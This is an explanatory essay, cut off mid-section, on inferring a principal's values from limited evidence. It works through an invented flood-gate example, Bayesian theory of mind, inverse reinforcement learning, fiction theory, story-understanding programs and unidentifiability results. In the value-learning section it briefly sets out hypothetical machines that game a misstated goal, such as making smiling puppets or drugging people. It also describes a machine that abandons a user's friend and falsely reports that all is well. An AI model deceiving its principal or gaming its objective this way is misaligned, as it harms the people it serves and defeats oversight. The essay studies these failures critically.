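# Inferring What a Principal Values from Limited Evidence

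## What is being inferred, about whom and from what?

People regularly work out what someone wants from a few things that person has done or said. Psychologists study this ability as "theory of mind", economists estimate preferences from people's choices, and computer scientists try to give machines a similar ability. In each field, the *principal* is the person or body whose values and goals are being inferred, and on whose behalf someone may act. The *observer* does the inferring and may be a reader, another person or an AI system. *Values* are what the principal cares about, including in situations she has never faced. A *goal* is narrower, because it is an outcome she is trying to bring about in a given situation.

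In a constructed case, a mayor orders her assistant to close the east flood gate during a storm. According to the assistant's map, this will send the water into the hospital. The mayor gives no reason for the order, and the assistant has no evidence of whether she has looked at the map.

The mayor may know that her order will flood the hospital and want that to happen. She may want what nearly any mayor would want and not know where the water will go. Or she may know where it will go and have a reason the assistant has not thought of. For example, the staff may have emptied the hospital an hour ago, and the gate may now protect the school where the patients are sheltering. Her order is an *instruction*, an utterance by which a principal tells someone what to do, and its wording is the same in all three cases.

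### Three hidden causes of one action

The mayor's order depends on three things the assistant cannot see: what she values, what she believes about the gates and the water, and how well she plans, meaning how reliably she turns those values and beliefs into a sensible order. Planning is easy to overlook, but a mayor who has studied the map and wants the hospital dry may still say "east" when her own reasoning pointed to the west gate.

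The order limits which combinations of values, beliefs and planning are plausible, but it does not reveal any one of them separately. If the assistant assumes that the mayor means well and thinks clearly, it will naturally conclude that she does not know about the hospital. If it instead assumes that she has read the map, it will naturally conclude that she means harm. Neither inference contains a logical error, and they differ because of what the assistant assumed before she spoke.

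Ordinary cases have the same structure. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds it closed. Most people would say that he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But he might be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that a slim chance justifies the walk. Both explanations fit the walk equally well, because a stronger desire for the book can make up for a weaker belief that the library is open. Circumstances change how plausible each explanation is. If Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday, it becomes more plausible that he is desperate for the book. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he probably knows that the library is closed and is looking for the return box.

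An observer with good grounds for fixing one of the unknowns can infer more about the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, gives an example from professional tennis. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, restricted the form the server's beliefs could take, and then used the direction of the serves to estimate what the server believed about the chances of each. Economists can also work in the opposite direction by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They then estimate those probabilities from data and solve for the preferences.

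The assumption that a tennis professional wants to win is hard to dispute. The assistant's assumptions about the mayor are less certain. She probably wants the hospital safe, but that is exactly the assumption that would be false if she were hostile, and the assistant is only guessing that she knows what the map shows.

### Bayes' rule and the noisy-choice model

To do the inference with numbers, researchers replace the everyday notions with stricter ones. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how much the principal values it. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in each situation. The mayor's policy, for example, specifies which gates she would order closed at every water level. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Since the observer cannot see the planner directly, he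 needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how values and beliefs produce actions.

Bayes' rule then says how an action should change the observer's opinion:

P(values, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs)

The left-hand side is the probability of a pairing of values and beliefs once the observer has seen the action. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those values and beliefs would act that way, and the second is the probability of the pairing beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every pairing under consideration, then scales the results to add up to one. A pairing the observer never considered, such as the mayor who is protecting the school, gets no probability, however well it would have explained the order.

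Planning is not a third unknown in the rule, because the first factor already includes the behavioural model. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) breaks that factor down into what the agent can see from where it stands, how its beliefs change with what it sees, and which actions it plans given its beliefs and desires.

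A behavioural model on which people always choose the best option would be brittle. One slip by the principal would have a probability of zero, and the observer would have to discard her true values for good. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the principal thinks they are. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) likewise describe a rational action as one that leads efficiently to the goal in the world the agent believes it is in. The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the principal picks at random, and as β grows she more reliably chooses the option she expects to be best.

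To put invented numbers on Harold's walk, suppose the book is worth 4 to him, the walk is worth −1, and he thinks there is a 50% chance the library is open. Going then has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and staying at home has a value of 0. With β = 1, the probability that he goes is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 73%. With β = 0 it is 50%, and with β = 5 it is 99.3%.

Suppose a second Harold is desperate. The book is worth 20 to him, but he sees only a one in ten chance that the library is open. His expected value from going is 0.1 × 20 − 1, which is again 1. He is therefore as likely to set out as the first Harold, whatever β is, and seeing him walk doesn't change the observer's odds between the two. Those odds depend only on what the observer thought beforehand, which is why the hour and the book under his arm matter so much.

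The walk is evidence against a Harold who does not care about the book. Going has a value of −1 for him, and with β = 1 he sets out only 27% of the time. If an observer initially considers this indifferent Harold and the first one equally likely, seeing him walk should raise the probability of the Harold who wants the book to 73%. With β = 5 the figure is 99.3%. A single action is stronger evidence when the observer assumes a higher β, so an observer who overrates the principal's consistency will infer too much from one order given in a storm. β is meaningful only relative to the units of value. Doubling every value in the example has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing using these choices alone. In their study of human observers, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set β to whatever made the model best match the participants'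 own judgements.

(The symbols vary. In Rawat and Rust β stands for something else, the discount on future rewards, and the noise has its own symbol, σ, which divides the expected value where β here multiplies it.)

Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the model by noting that people make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the person always picks what is best for her, and her choices look random only because she responds to considerations that the observer cannot see. Under suitable assumptions, both accounts lead to choice probabilities of the same form, but they differ on how the observer should interpret an odd choice. The observer should suspect a slip under the first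 account, but under the second should take the choice to reflect something she cared about. The assistant would need to keep this second possibility open about the school.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error how to score well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, an agent computes a policy from a reward function that the observer doesn't know, and the observer uses the policy to recover a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. Cognitive scientists use a closely related method called Bayesian inverse planning. As *AutoToM* (2025) describes it, the observer inverts a model of how a rational agent's mental states lead to actions, to infer the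 agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

According to Skalse and Abate, most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three behavioural models, in which the agent always takes the best action, follows the noisy-choice model (which they call Boltzmann rationality), or maximises reward plus a bonus for more random behaviour. They stress that several reward functions usually fit the same policy and that no simple behavioural model is true of people. Just as important for the flood gate example, the agent in the standard formulas plans with a single description of how the environment works, with no separate entry for its mistaken beliefs about that environment. An observer who filled in that description from the map would have assumed that the mayor's beliefs matched the map.

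Such inferences depend heavily on assumptions. The best-known argument for having machines make them anyway comes from Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares asks how to build an intelligent machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators (here called principals) intended. He argues for *value learning*, in which a machine learns what people value from evidence, because writing those values down in advance does not work. If a very capable system is told to cure cancer, for example, nothing in the goal as written rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

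Patching the goal does not help much either. Soares discusses an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, who later acknowledged the flaw, to have a machine maximise signs of happiness in faces, voices and posture. The easiest way to do that is to make small smiling puppets. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain directly. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still maximises the wrong quantity. These are thought experiments, but Soares also describes a small real case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

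His indirect alternative is to train a system to recognise what is valuable. This might be possible even if nobody can define value by hand, since people can train a system to recognise cats without being able to write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Soares did not think that existing methods were enough for this, and one of his objections is that a person may be satisfied only because he believes something false. For example, a man has a friend who must go into hiding. His machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the man's comfort, and report that all is well. If the man trusts the report, he may prefer what he sees in the second case, though most people in his place would be appalled if they knew the facts. A machine that judged his values by his satisfaction, without accounting for what he believed, would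 learn to deceive him.

Soares adds that a machine could understand people's intentions perfectly and have no inclination to act on them, so getting it to care about those intentions is a separate problem from working out what they are.

### Inferring values and imitating behaviour

A machine could copy the principal or predict what she will do next with far fewer assumptions than it needs to infer what she values. With enough records of the mayor's past storms, an assistant could forecast her orders without any theory of why she gives them. But correctly predicting that she will order the east gate closed, or ordering it closed as she would, doesn't help the assistant decide what she would want done if she had the map in front of her.

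For this reason Skalse and Abate hold the two uses of inverse reinforcement learning to different standards. The inferred reward function must match what the person really wants if the purpose is to understand them, but not if engineers only need it to produce a good copy of the person's behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on whether a machine could learn everything that humans care about, argues that imitation can at best equal the human, whereas a machine with the right values could serve those values better than the human did. In the discussion below the essay, its author says that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make. Imitation doesn't require one, because a machine can copy a mistake without recognising it.

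Values also carry over to circumstances with no behaviour to copy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data show almost nothing about what Danes would do under a lower tax. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under different taxes. They calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This result comes from a simulation and is only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

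The survey also reports a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. A system trained to match expert behaviour failed completely, while one that had recovered a reward function used it to learn a new, crawling gait. The theorem behind their method covers only a narrow range of cases, in which each action has one possible outcome in a given situation and the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action.

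## What do readers infer when they assume a story's characters are moral?

If the flood-gate case were the opening of a short story, most readers would assume within a page that the mayor wants the hospital dry, conclude that nobody has shown her the map, and expect her to find out. They would infer all this without the author stating it, just as they would assume that the mayor has lungs and that water runs downhill. Philosophers have proposed fairly exact rules for how readers fill in such facts.

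### Two ways to fill the gaps

Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has two kidneys, but a reader who assumed he had three would be wrong. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explained this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A claim is true in the Holmes stories if it holds in the worlds that differ least from ours, out of all those where someone tells the stories as known fact. Holmes has three kidneys in some of these worlds, but they differ from ours more than they need to. Lewis also gave an alternative, which compares these worlds with the "belief worlds" of the community where the story originated, roughly the worlds in which everything that community openly believed is true.

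Walton (1994), in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*, has names for rough versions of the two rules. Under the *Reality Principle*, readers make the fictional world as much like the real one as the text allows. Under the *Mutual Belief Principle*, they make it as much like the world the author and original audience believed they lived in as the text allows. In Walton's example, a medieval storyteller describes a sick man who recovers after bloodletting, and expects listeners to conclude that the treatment cured him. Modern readers know that bloodletting doesn't work, but Walton thinks they may well accept the cure within the story, because the story could otherwise lose its point.

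The choice of principle can change what characters know and intend. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a stepfather killed a young woman by sending a snake to her along a bell rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the zoologist Carl Gans's 1970 objection that the snake is a Russell's viper, which cannot climb a rope. If Doyle's readers took it for granted that snakes can do this, the Mutual Belief Principle makes it true in the story. Holmes then knows how the woman died, and the stepfather had a workable method of murder. Under the Reality Principle, Holmes merely believes that he has solved the case, and the stepfather is harder to interpret. He keeps exotic animals, so he may know that a viper can't climb a rope. If he does, he can't have meant the snake to kill by that route, and the reader must find some other reason for the rope. If he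 doesn't, he is still a would-be murderer, but his plan could not have worked.

The Reality Principle does not settle which of these men the stepfather is. It determines how vipers behave in the story, but not how much he knows about them, since many real people are wrong about snakes. A reader who assumes he knows whatever the reader knows is adding an assumption, an example of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge. The mayor's assistant would make the same mistake by assuming that the mayor has seen the map.

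Readers also draw on other stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes storytelling as a game of make-believe in which the audience pretends to learn history. Like real students of history, the audience combines several sources. A dragon called Scrulch can breathe fire even if the tale never mentions it, because dragons in other tales do. Similarly, a reader of fairy tales may suspect a stepmother before she has done anything. Walton warns that in an enormous range of cases neither of the two principles comes close to describing what readers do.

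### Why readers reject a story's morals

Walton noticed that readers are far less flexible about morality than about facts concerning snakes or medicine. If an author writes that a village in Scotland vanishes and reappears every hundred years, it does so in the story. But if she writes that Giselda did right to kill her baby because it was a girl, Walton expects readers to be appalled by the narrator and to go on thinking that Giselda did wrong, even within the story. He says he would not change his mind if he learned that the author and her whole society approved of abandoning children. He keeps to the Reality Principle on moral questions, even where he would give it up on questions about bloodletting.

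Readers can easily do this because they already know that some narrators can't be trusted. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave makes bigger and bigger boasts about being the best at everything. Listeners conclude that, in the song, he is lying. Readers treat Giselda's narrator similarly, as one more person with opinions. Walton thinks the same would happen with a picture of an interracial couple titled "Shame!". Viewers would attribute the sentiment to whoever chose the title and would still see nothing shameful in the couple.

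Moral distaste can explain why readers avoid imagining a repugnant view, but not why they deny that it is true in the story. People may fear that imagining such a view will make them a little more inclined to hold it, and Walton agrees that this happens. He compares it to picking a cricket team by coin toss, pretending to support it, and really supporting it by the end of the season. But someone who refuses to imagine that the Holocaust was a hoax can still recognise that it was one in a certain novel.

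Walton's better evidence is a bad knock-knock joke. An author can write that it is hilarious and describe a fictional audience laughing hard at it, but readers will still think the joke is feeble and the audience easily pleased. Nobody feels strongly about the joke, so moral passion cannot be the cause of their resistance. Walton suggests that readers let authors change the facts but resist changes to which facts make an act evil or a joke funny. He calls this resistance a mystery, though his best guess is that people cannot fully imagine such connections being different. He also allows for exceptions, most likely in works where a moral outlook stays in the background and the author never argues for it.

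All this is about what is right and wrong in a story, not what its characters think is right. Walton is explicit that a character, or a whole planet's population, can approve of genocide. A reader who is certain that flooding a hospital is wrong therefore still doesn't know whether the mayor agrees. To infer that he does, the reader must also assume that characters mostly want what the reader thinks they should want.

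### Programs that read stories

Researchers who tried to make computers understand stories in the 1970s and 1980s had to write premises of this kind into their programs. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson supplied much of the vocabulary in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). In their approach, understanding an action means finding the plan it belongs to and the goal that plan serves. They sorted goals into types such as preserving one's health, achieving a position or enjoying oneself. Robert Wilensky's program PAM applied this approach to a story in which a hungry woman picks up a Michelin Guide and gets into her car. PAM had to find a plan for dealing with hunger that included reading a restaurant guide.

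Jaime Carbonell modeled how people's priorities differ. His program POLITICS represented an ideology as a *goal tree*, a hierarchy showing which goals matter more and which are only means to others, so it could interpret the same event as a conservative or a liberal would. He later described personality traits as changes to a standard tree. For an ambitious person, achievement goals move up and the goal of protecting other people moves down. An observer using this method doesn't have to assume that everyone has the same priorities, but still needs a standard tree to start from.

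In *Ethical Understanding* (1988), Reeves argued that story programs had left out a fundamental component, the reader's moral judgement of the characters. He built a program, THUNDER, to supply that judgement and demonstrated it on a probably apocryphal story, reportedly printed in an Australian newspaper. Two men on a hunting trip catch a rabbit and, for fun, tie a stick of dynamite to it. They light the fuse and let the rabbit go, and it runs for cover under their truck.

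THUNDER begins evaluating the characters at the first sentence. The capture defeats the rabbit's goal of staying free, so the program records a sympathetic assessment of the rabbit and a negative one of the men. It also identifies the relationship of captor and captive, which obliges captors to protect the captive's health and captives to try to escape.

The second sentence poses a puzzle much like the one about the Michelin Guide, because the program must work out how tying dynamite to a rabbit could be fun. It first retrieves its stored knowledge that people use dynamite to destroy things by lighting the fuse and getting away. This explains how the rabbit would die, but not why the men would find that fun. A further search finds an entry that Reeves labelled "Sado-Pleasures", which says that some people enjoy watching animals die. The men's plan now makes sense, and because they stand to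 gain by breaking their obligation to a captive, THUNDER classifies the situation as "Taking-Advantage". This is one of Reeves's *belief conflict patterns*, which represent a reader's sense that something in the story should not be happening.

From then on, THUNDER uses the pattern to guide its reading. When bad characters are about to succeed, the program looks for a reason the success won't be real, or for a loss that will follow from it. It infers that the dynamite will kill the rabbit and destroy the truck, and it treats the loss of the truck as the resolution of the conflict. Its stock lesson for Taking-Advantage is that victims will want to retaliate, which doesn't fit because the rabbit was running away and had no thought of revenge. So the program traces the loss back to its causes. The men had counted on the rabbit to carry the dynamite away from them, but it ran under the truck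 to escape them. The program then derives a more general lesson, that taking advantage of others is wrong because the way one does it may cause one's own plans to fail.

The program infers the men's goal from the phrase about having fun and a stored fact about human cruelty. The imagined reader finds that goal repellent. The reader's morality plays no part in inferring the goal, but it determines which problems the program looks for, what it predicts will happen next and what lesson it draws. The loss of the truck is a punishment by the reader's standards, but the men would see it as bad luck.

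Reeves's first paper is slightly careless in describing the captors' obligation to protect the rabbit as a goal they have. Reeves (1989), *Computing Value Judgments During Story Understanding*, corrects this by treating an obligation as a belief that someone should have a goal, whether or not he has it. The program stores obligations and goals separately to avoid confusing them.

The later paper also gives rules for working out what a character must have been thinking when he does something the program evaluates as a mistake. In one example, John decides to save money by never changing the oil in his new car. Either he doesn't know that this will ruin the engine, or he knows and cares more about saving money now than about the cost of another car later. A missing belief and different priorities are also two of the explanations for the mayor's order.

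THUNDER applies different rules to plans that harm other people. If John robs a bank, it infers that he ranks his own goal above the depositors' money, and that he thinks robbery is either the only way to reach that goal or an easier way than the others. Reeves justifies this by observing that people don't go out of their way to do wrong, so a wrongdoer must have a motive and a rationale. The rule doesn't cover a person who doesn't realise he is doing harm. Reeves does say elsewhere that the program must check whether a character knows what he is causing, and that locking one's keys in the car is stupid but not evil. Without that check, the rule would lead THUNDER to infer that the mayor puts another goal above her patients.

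The program's values also decide where an explanation stops. A *terminal goal* is one that a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one she wants only as a means. Getting money is not on THUNDER's list of values, so when the program reads that John robbed a bank, it keeps searching until it finds something on the list that the money could buy, such as possessions or parties. It would misread a miser who wanted the money for its own sake as someone saving up for something. When John takes steroids to improve his physique, the program classifies the plan as wrong because it ranks health above self-esteem, regardless of how John ranks them. Reeves acknowledged that the results depend on the program's values, and he designed the list so that a programmer could rearrange it. He gives the example of a student who kills himself after failing at school. A Catholic would judge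 the suicide a mortal sin, while a samurai would judge it better than living in disgrace.

### How moral judgement affects people's inferences

Reeves assumed that human readers do something like this. Philosophers and psychologists later tested how much people's moral views affect what they believe about another person's mind. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In one, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

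Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said he had *not* helped it intentionally. In both versions, the chairman knows equally well what will happen and cares equally little. Knobe's result suggests that if the mayor had said she did not care where the water went, people would call the flooding of the hospital intentional but would not give her the same credit for saving a school.

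On one interpretation this is a bias, in which people condemn the outcome first and then adjust their judgment of the person's mental state to fit. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo disagreed in *Norms Inform Mental State Ascriptions* (2010). They argued from three experiments that breaking a norm is better evidence about a person's mind than following one, even when the norm has nothing to do with morality.

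Bayes' rule shows why that could be so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all chairmen care about the environment. Nearly every chairman would approve a profitable programme that also helps the environment, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a chairman cares from seeing him approve it. If the programme harms the environment, perhaps 10% of those who care would approve it and 90% of those who don't. An observer who sees a chairman approve it should then be 90% sure that he doesn't care. The moral norm enters the calculation as a fact about how people usually behave, so an observer who left it out would be ignoring evidence.

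This is a good defence of using norms to infer mental states that nobody has described. It works less well for Knobe's original story, because the chairman says in both versions that he is indifferent, so readers have much less to infer. The asymmetry itself is well established. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological findings in laboratories around the world. They found the asymmetry again with several thousand participants, and the effect was at least as large as Knobe's. The replication doesn't show whether people are biased or drawing a sensible inference, because both accounts predict the same answers.

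A second group of experiments bears more directly on values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people whether changes in someone's behaviour reflected the person's "true self", or what that person is like deep down. Participants tended to see changes for the better as reflecting the true self and changes for the worse as departing from it. What counted as better depended on the participant. When liberals and conservatives read about the same changes, each group was more inclined to see the true self in behaviour it approved of.

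Uttich and Lombrozo's defence does not easily cover this result. Two observers with the same evidence about the same person reached different conclusions about his deepest values because their own politics differed. A norm is good evidence about someone to the extent that the people around him follow it, so an observer's own norm is evidence only if there is reason to think the two of them share it. The participants may not have been predicting anything, and calling something a person's true self may be partly a way of praising it. Even so, an assistant who acted on what he took to be the mayor's true self would risk serving his own values instead of hers.

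The finding seems to hold outside the United States. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues, including two of the original authors, reported that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also think of the true self as good, as do people with a low opinion of humanity. These results support the general tendency more than the split by politics, which would need its own replications.

### Learning values from stories

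If stories contain so much moral information, a machine might learn human values by reading them. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed this in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). In their example, an agent has to fetch a prescription drug, and the quickest way is to take it without paying. Stories about ordinary visits to a pharmacy would teach it to wait in line. Riedl and Harrison paid people to write stories and extracted a reward signal from them. A reinforcement learning agent trained on that signal learned to avoid breaking social norms whenever it could.

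Such stories are expensive, so Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used a cheaper source, *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since the 1940s. In each strip, two boys face the same everyday situation, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus always behaves badly. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and labelled all of Gallant's actions normative and all of Goofus's non-normative. They trained several models on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

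BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before this training and 90.8% after it. Twenty adult readers labelled 81.8% correctly. The trained model matched the comic's verdicts more often than the readers did, which makes sense if the readers were using their own judgement and the model had learned the conventions of one comic strip.

Al Nahian and colleagues then tested the trained models on other fiction without further training. On one collection, taken from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, BERT was 74.1% accurate. However, its reported error rates imply that about a quarter of those phrases carried the rarer of the two labels, so always guessing the more common one would have done just as well. A better measure is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. BERT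 scored 0.34 on *Plotto*, compared with 0.82 on the comic, so some knowledge of norms carried over, but much less than the accuracy suggests. Some additional training on *Plotto* raised the correlation to 0.54.

The test collections also show that many people's values can enter such a dataset. The researchers removed plot ideas from *Plotto* that they considered racist or misogynistic. They paid participants to label the rest by whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, and discarded phrases on which the participants disagreed too much. For a collection of science fiction plots, they asked participants to judge each action by the norms of its fictional universe. If Walton is right that readers find this hard when the norms are moral, some of the labels will reflect the participants' own standards.

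None of this shows what Goofus wants or why he behaves as he does, because the model is given one sentence at a time, without context, and each label depends only on which boy acted. The model learns the magazine's moral judgement of him, which Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge is Western and specifically American. They also note that someone could train a model to prefer Goofus by swapping the labels. The method works as well as it does because the comic's writers set out to teach good behaviour and readers know it. Lewis had described this kind of arrangement, in which readers can learn about the real world from fiction if they and the author understand that the author will not depart from what he believes is true on general questions. Lewis added that the author may be mistaken, or may want to deceive them.

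Most fiction comes without labels, so readers must draw the lesson themselves. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied how much those lessons vary. They took the Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and machine-translated the summaries so that each existed in 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588. Wu and Piper then had language models write morals for the same summaries while simulating a native speaker from the relevant country, and measured how similar the morals were in meaning.

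People who shared a language agreed only slightly more than people who didn't. The average similarity across languages was 0.42, and sharing a language added 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study had three readers per story in each language, so it could easily have missed subtle cultural effects, and it gives little support to strong claims about them.

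The difference between people and models was much clearer. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, were closer to individual human morals than the human morals were to one another, but they varied far less from language to language. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. When GPT-4o classified the morals by a standard list of ten basic values, it found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and only 2.6% of the models'. Gemini's figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the percentages depend heavily on which model does the classifying, but both models found that human morals more often lacked all ten values. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones under every condition Wu and Piper tested.

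The researchers had replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked machine-written. This could have exaggerated the contrast, but the main similarity results held when they put those morals back. A model trained on such answers would learn what many readers approve of and lose the less common readings, but that would not teach it what the characters value. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. Wu and Piper note that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share them. Either reader could draw that lesson without deciding why the ant refused.

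## Why can behaviour alone not settle what a principal values?

Seeing more of the mayor's orders would help an assistant narrow down what she wants. After fifty storms, he would know which gates she closes at which water levels, and he could rule out many explanations that fit her first order. But even if he knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation, he could not work out from that alone what she wanted.

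### Rescaled rewards and thin evidence

*Unidentifiability* means that several different answers fit all possible evidence of a given kind equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability concerns how the observer writes the reward function down. Someone who values four situations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like someone who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding the same number to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, never changes which action is best, so the observer can adopt a convention, such as setting the worst situation to 0 and the best to 1.

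Amin and Singh include a second case in the same category. If the mayor valued everything equally, every action would be equally good for her, so no observation can rule out that she is indifferent to everything. They therefore define a method as successful if it finds the right reward function for everyone who cares about something, whatever answer it gives for someone who doesn't.

*Experimental* unidentifiability comes from having too little evidence. Suppose the mayor orders the east gate closed, which floods the hospital and keeps the water out of the market. That one order can't show whether she wanted the hospital flooded or accepted it to save the market. Her choice in a storm that wouldn't reach the market even with the gate open would distinguish the two explanations, provided that she knows where the water goes and always chooses the best option by her own values.

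Each new environment rules out some reward functions, and the true one must be among those that remain. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. A psychologist building mazes for a mouse has something like this freedom, but the mayor's assistant can't create a storm to see how the mayor responds.

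An observer who can't experiment may still be able to use what they infer from behaviour. Skalse and Abate found that the ambiguity left by the three standard behavioural models is harmless if a machine uses the inferred reward function in the same environment where it learned it. They could not guarantee this for a new environment.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Amin and Singh's solution requires a principal who behaves optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a *planner-reward pair*, made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and confusions. A pair fits the observed policy π if

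p(R) = π

To separate this problem from thin evidence, they assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. He can already predict everything the mayor will do, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They call the proof trivial, and it takes one line, because there is always a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The mayor may love the hospital, hate it or care only about stamps, and in each case some planner would lead her to give the same orders.

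Suppose she makes two decisions, each with two possible actions. In the storm she can close the east gate, which floods the hospital, or the west gate, which does not. Afterwards she can send ambulances to the hospital or hold them back. She closes the east gate and then sends the ambulances. The natural reading is that she wants the patients safe and mixed up the gates. The table lists this reading first, followed by four others that lead to the same two orders.

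| How she plans | Reward for east / west gate | Reward for sending / holding ambulances | What she is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes up the gates, otherwise picks the higher reward | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Wants the patients safe and got the gate wrong |
| Always picks the higher reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Wanted exactly what she did |
| Always picks the lower reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Wanted the opposite both times and failed both times |
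| Gives these orders whatever the rewards are | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Wants nothing |
| Gets the gates right, otherwise picks the lower reward | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Wants the patients harmed and sent the ambulances by mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth rows *degenerate* pairs. An observer can construct them for any behaviour without understanding it. For the perfect planner, he writes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. For the perfectly anti-rational planner, he reverses the signs, and for the indifferent planner, he sets every reward to zero.

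To get the last row from the first, the observer reverses the sign of every reward and also makes the planner treat each reward as if its sign were reversed. The two changes cancel, so the same behaviour fits either a kind mayor who made a mistake at the gate or a cruel one who made a mistake with the ambulances.

Watching the mayor for longer does not help. If she goes on to visit the patients, the perfect planner's reward function can assign a 1 to visiting too, and under the explanation that she is cruel, the visit is one more mistake. Amin and Singh could use new environments to eliminate reward functions because they had fixed the planner in advance. If the planner is also unknown, the observer can always keep a reward function by changing the planner to fit the new behaviour.

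Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as *regret*, the value the principal loses, judged by her true reward function, when a machine doesn't follow the best policy. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for any policy the machine might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

A choice between two gates shows where the half comes from. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong gate can lower the mayor's reward by at most 2. A machine that commits to one gate loses the full 2 if she has the least favourable reward function. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, which is the best guarantee available. Unless the observer assumes something about how the mayor plans, watching her for a lifetime gives him no better guarantee than the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann regard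 this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without an extra premise.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, fails here. Most scientists would use it to dismiss the stranger rows of the table as contrived. It works well when fitting curves to data, even though infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points.

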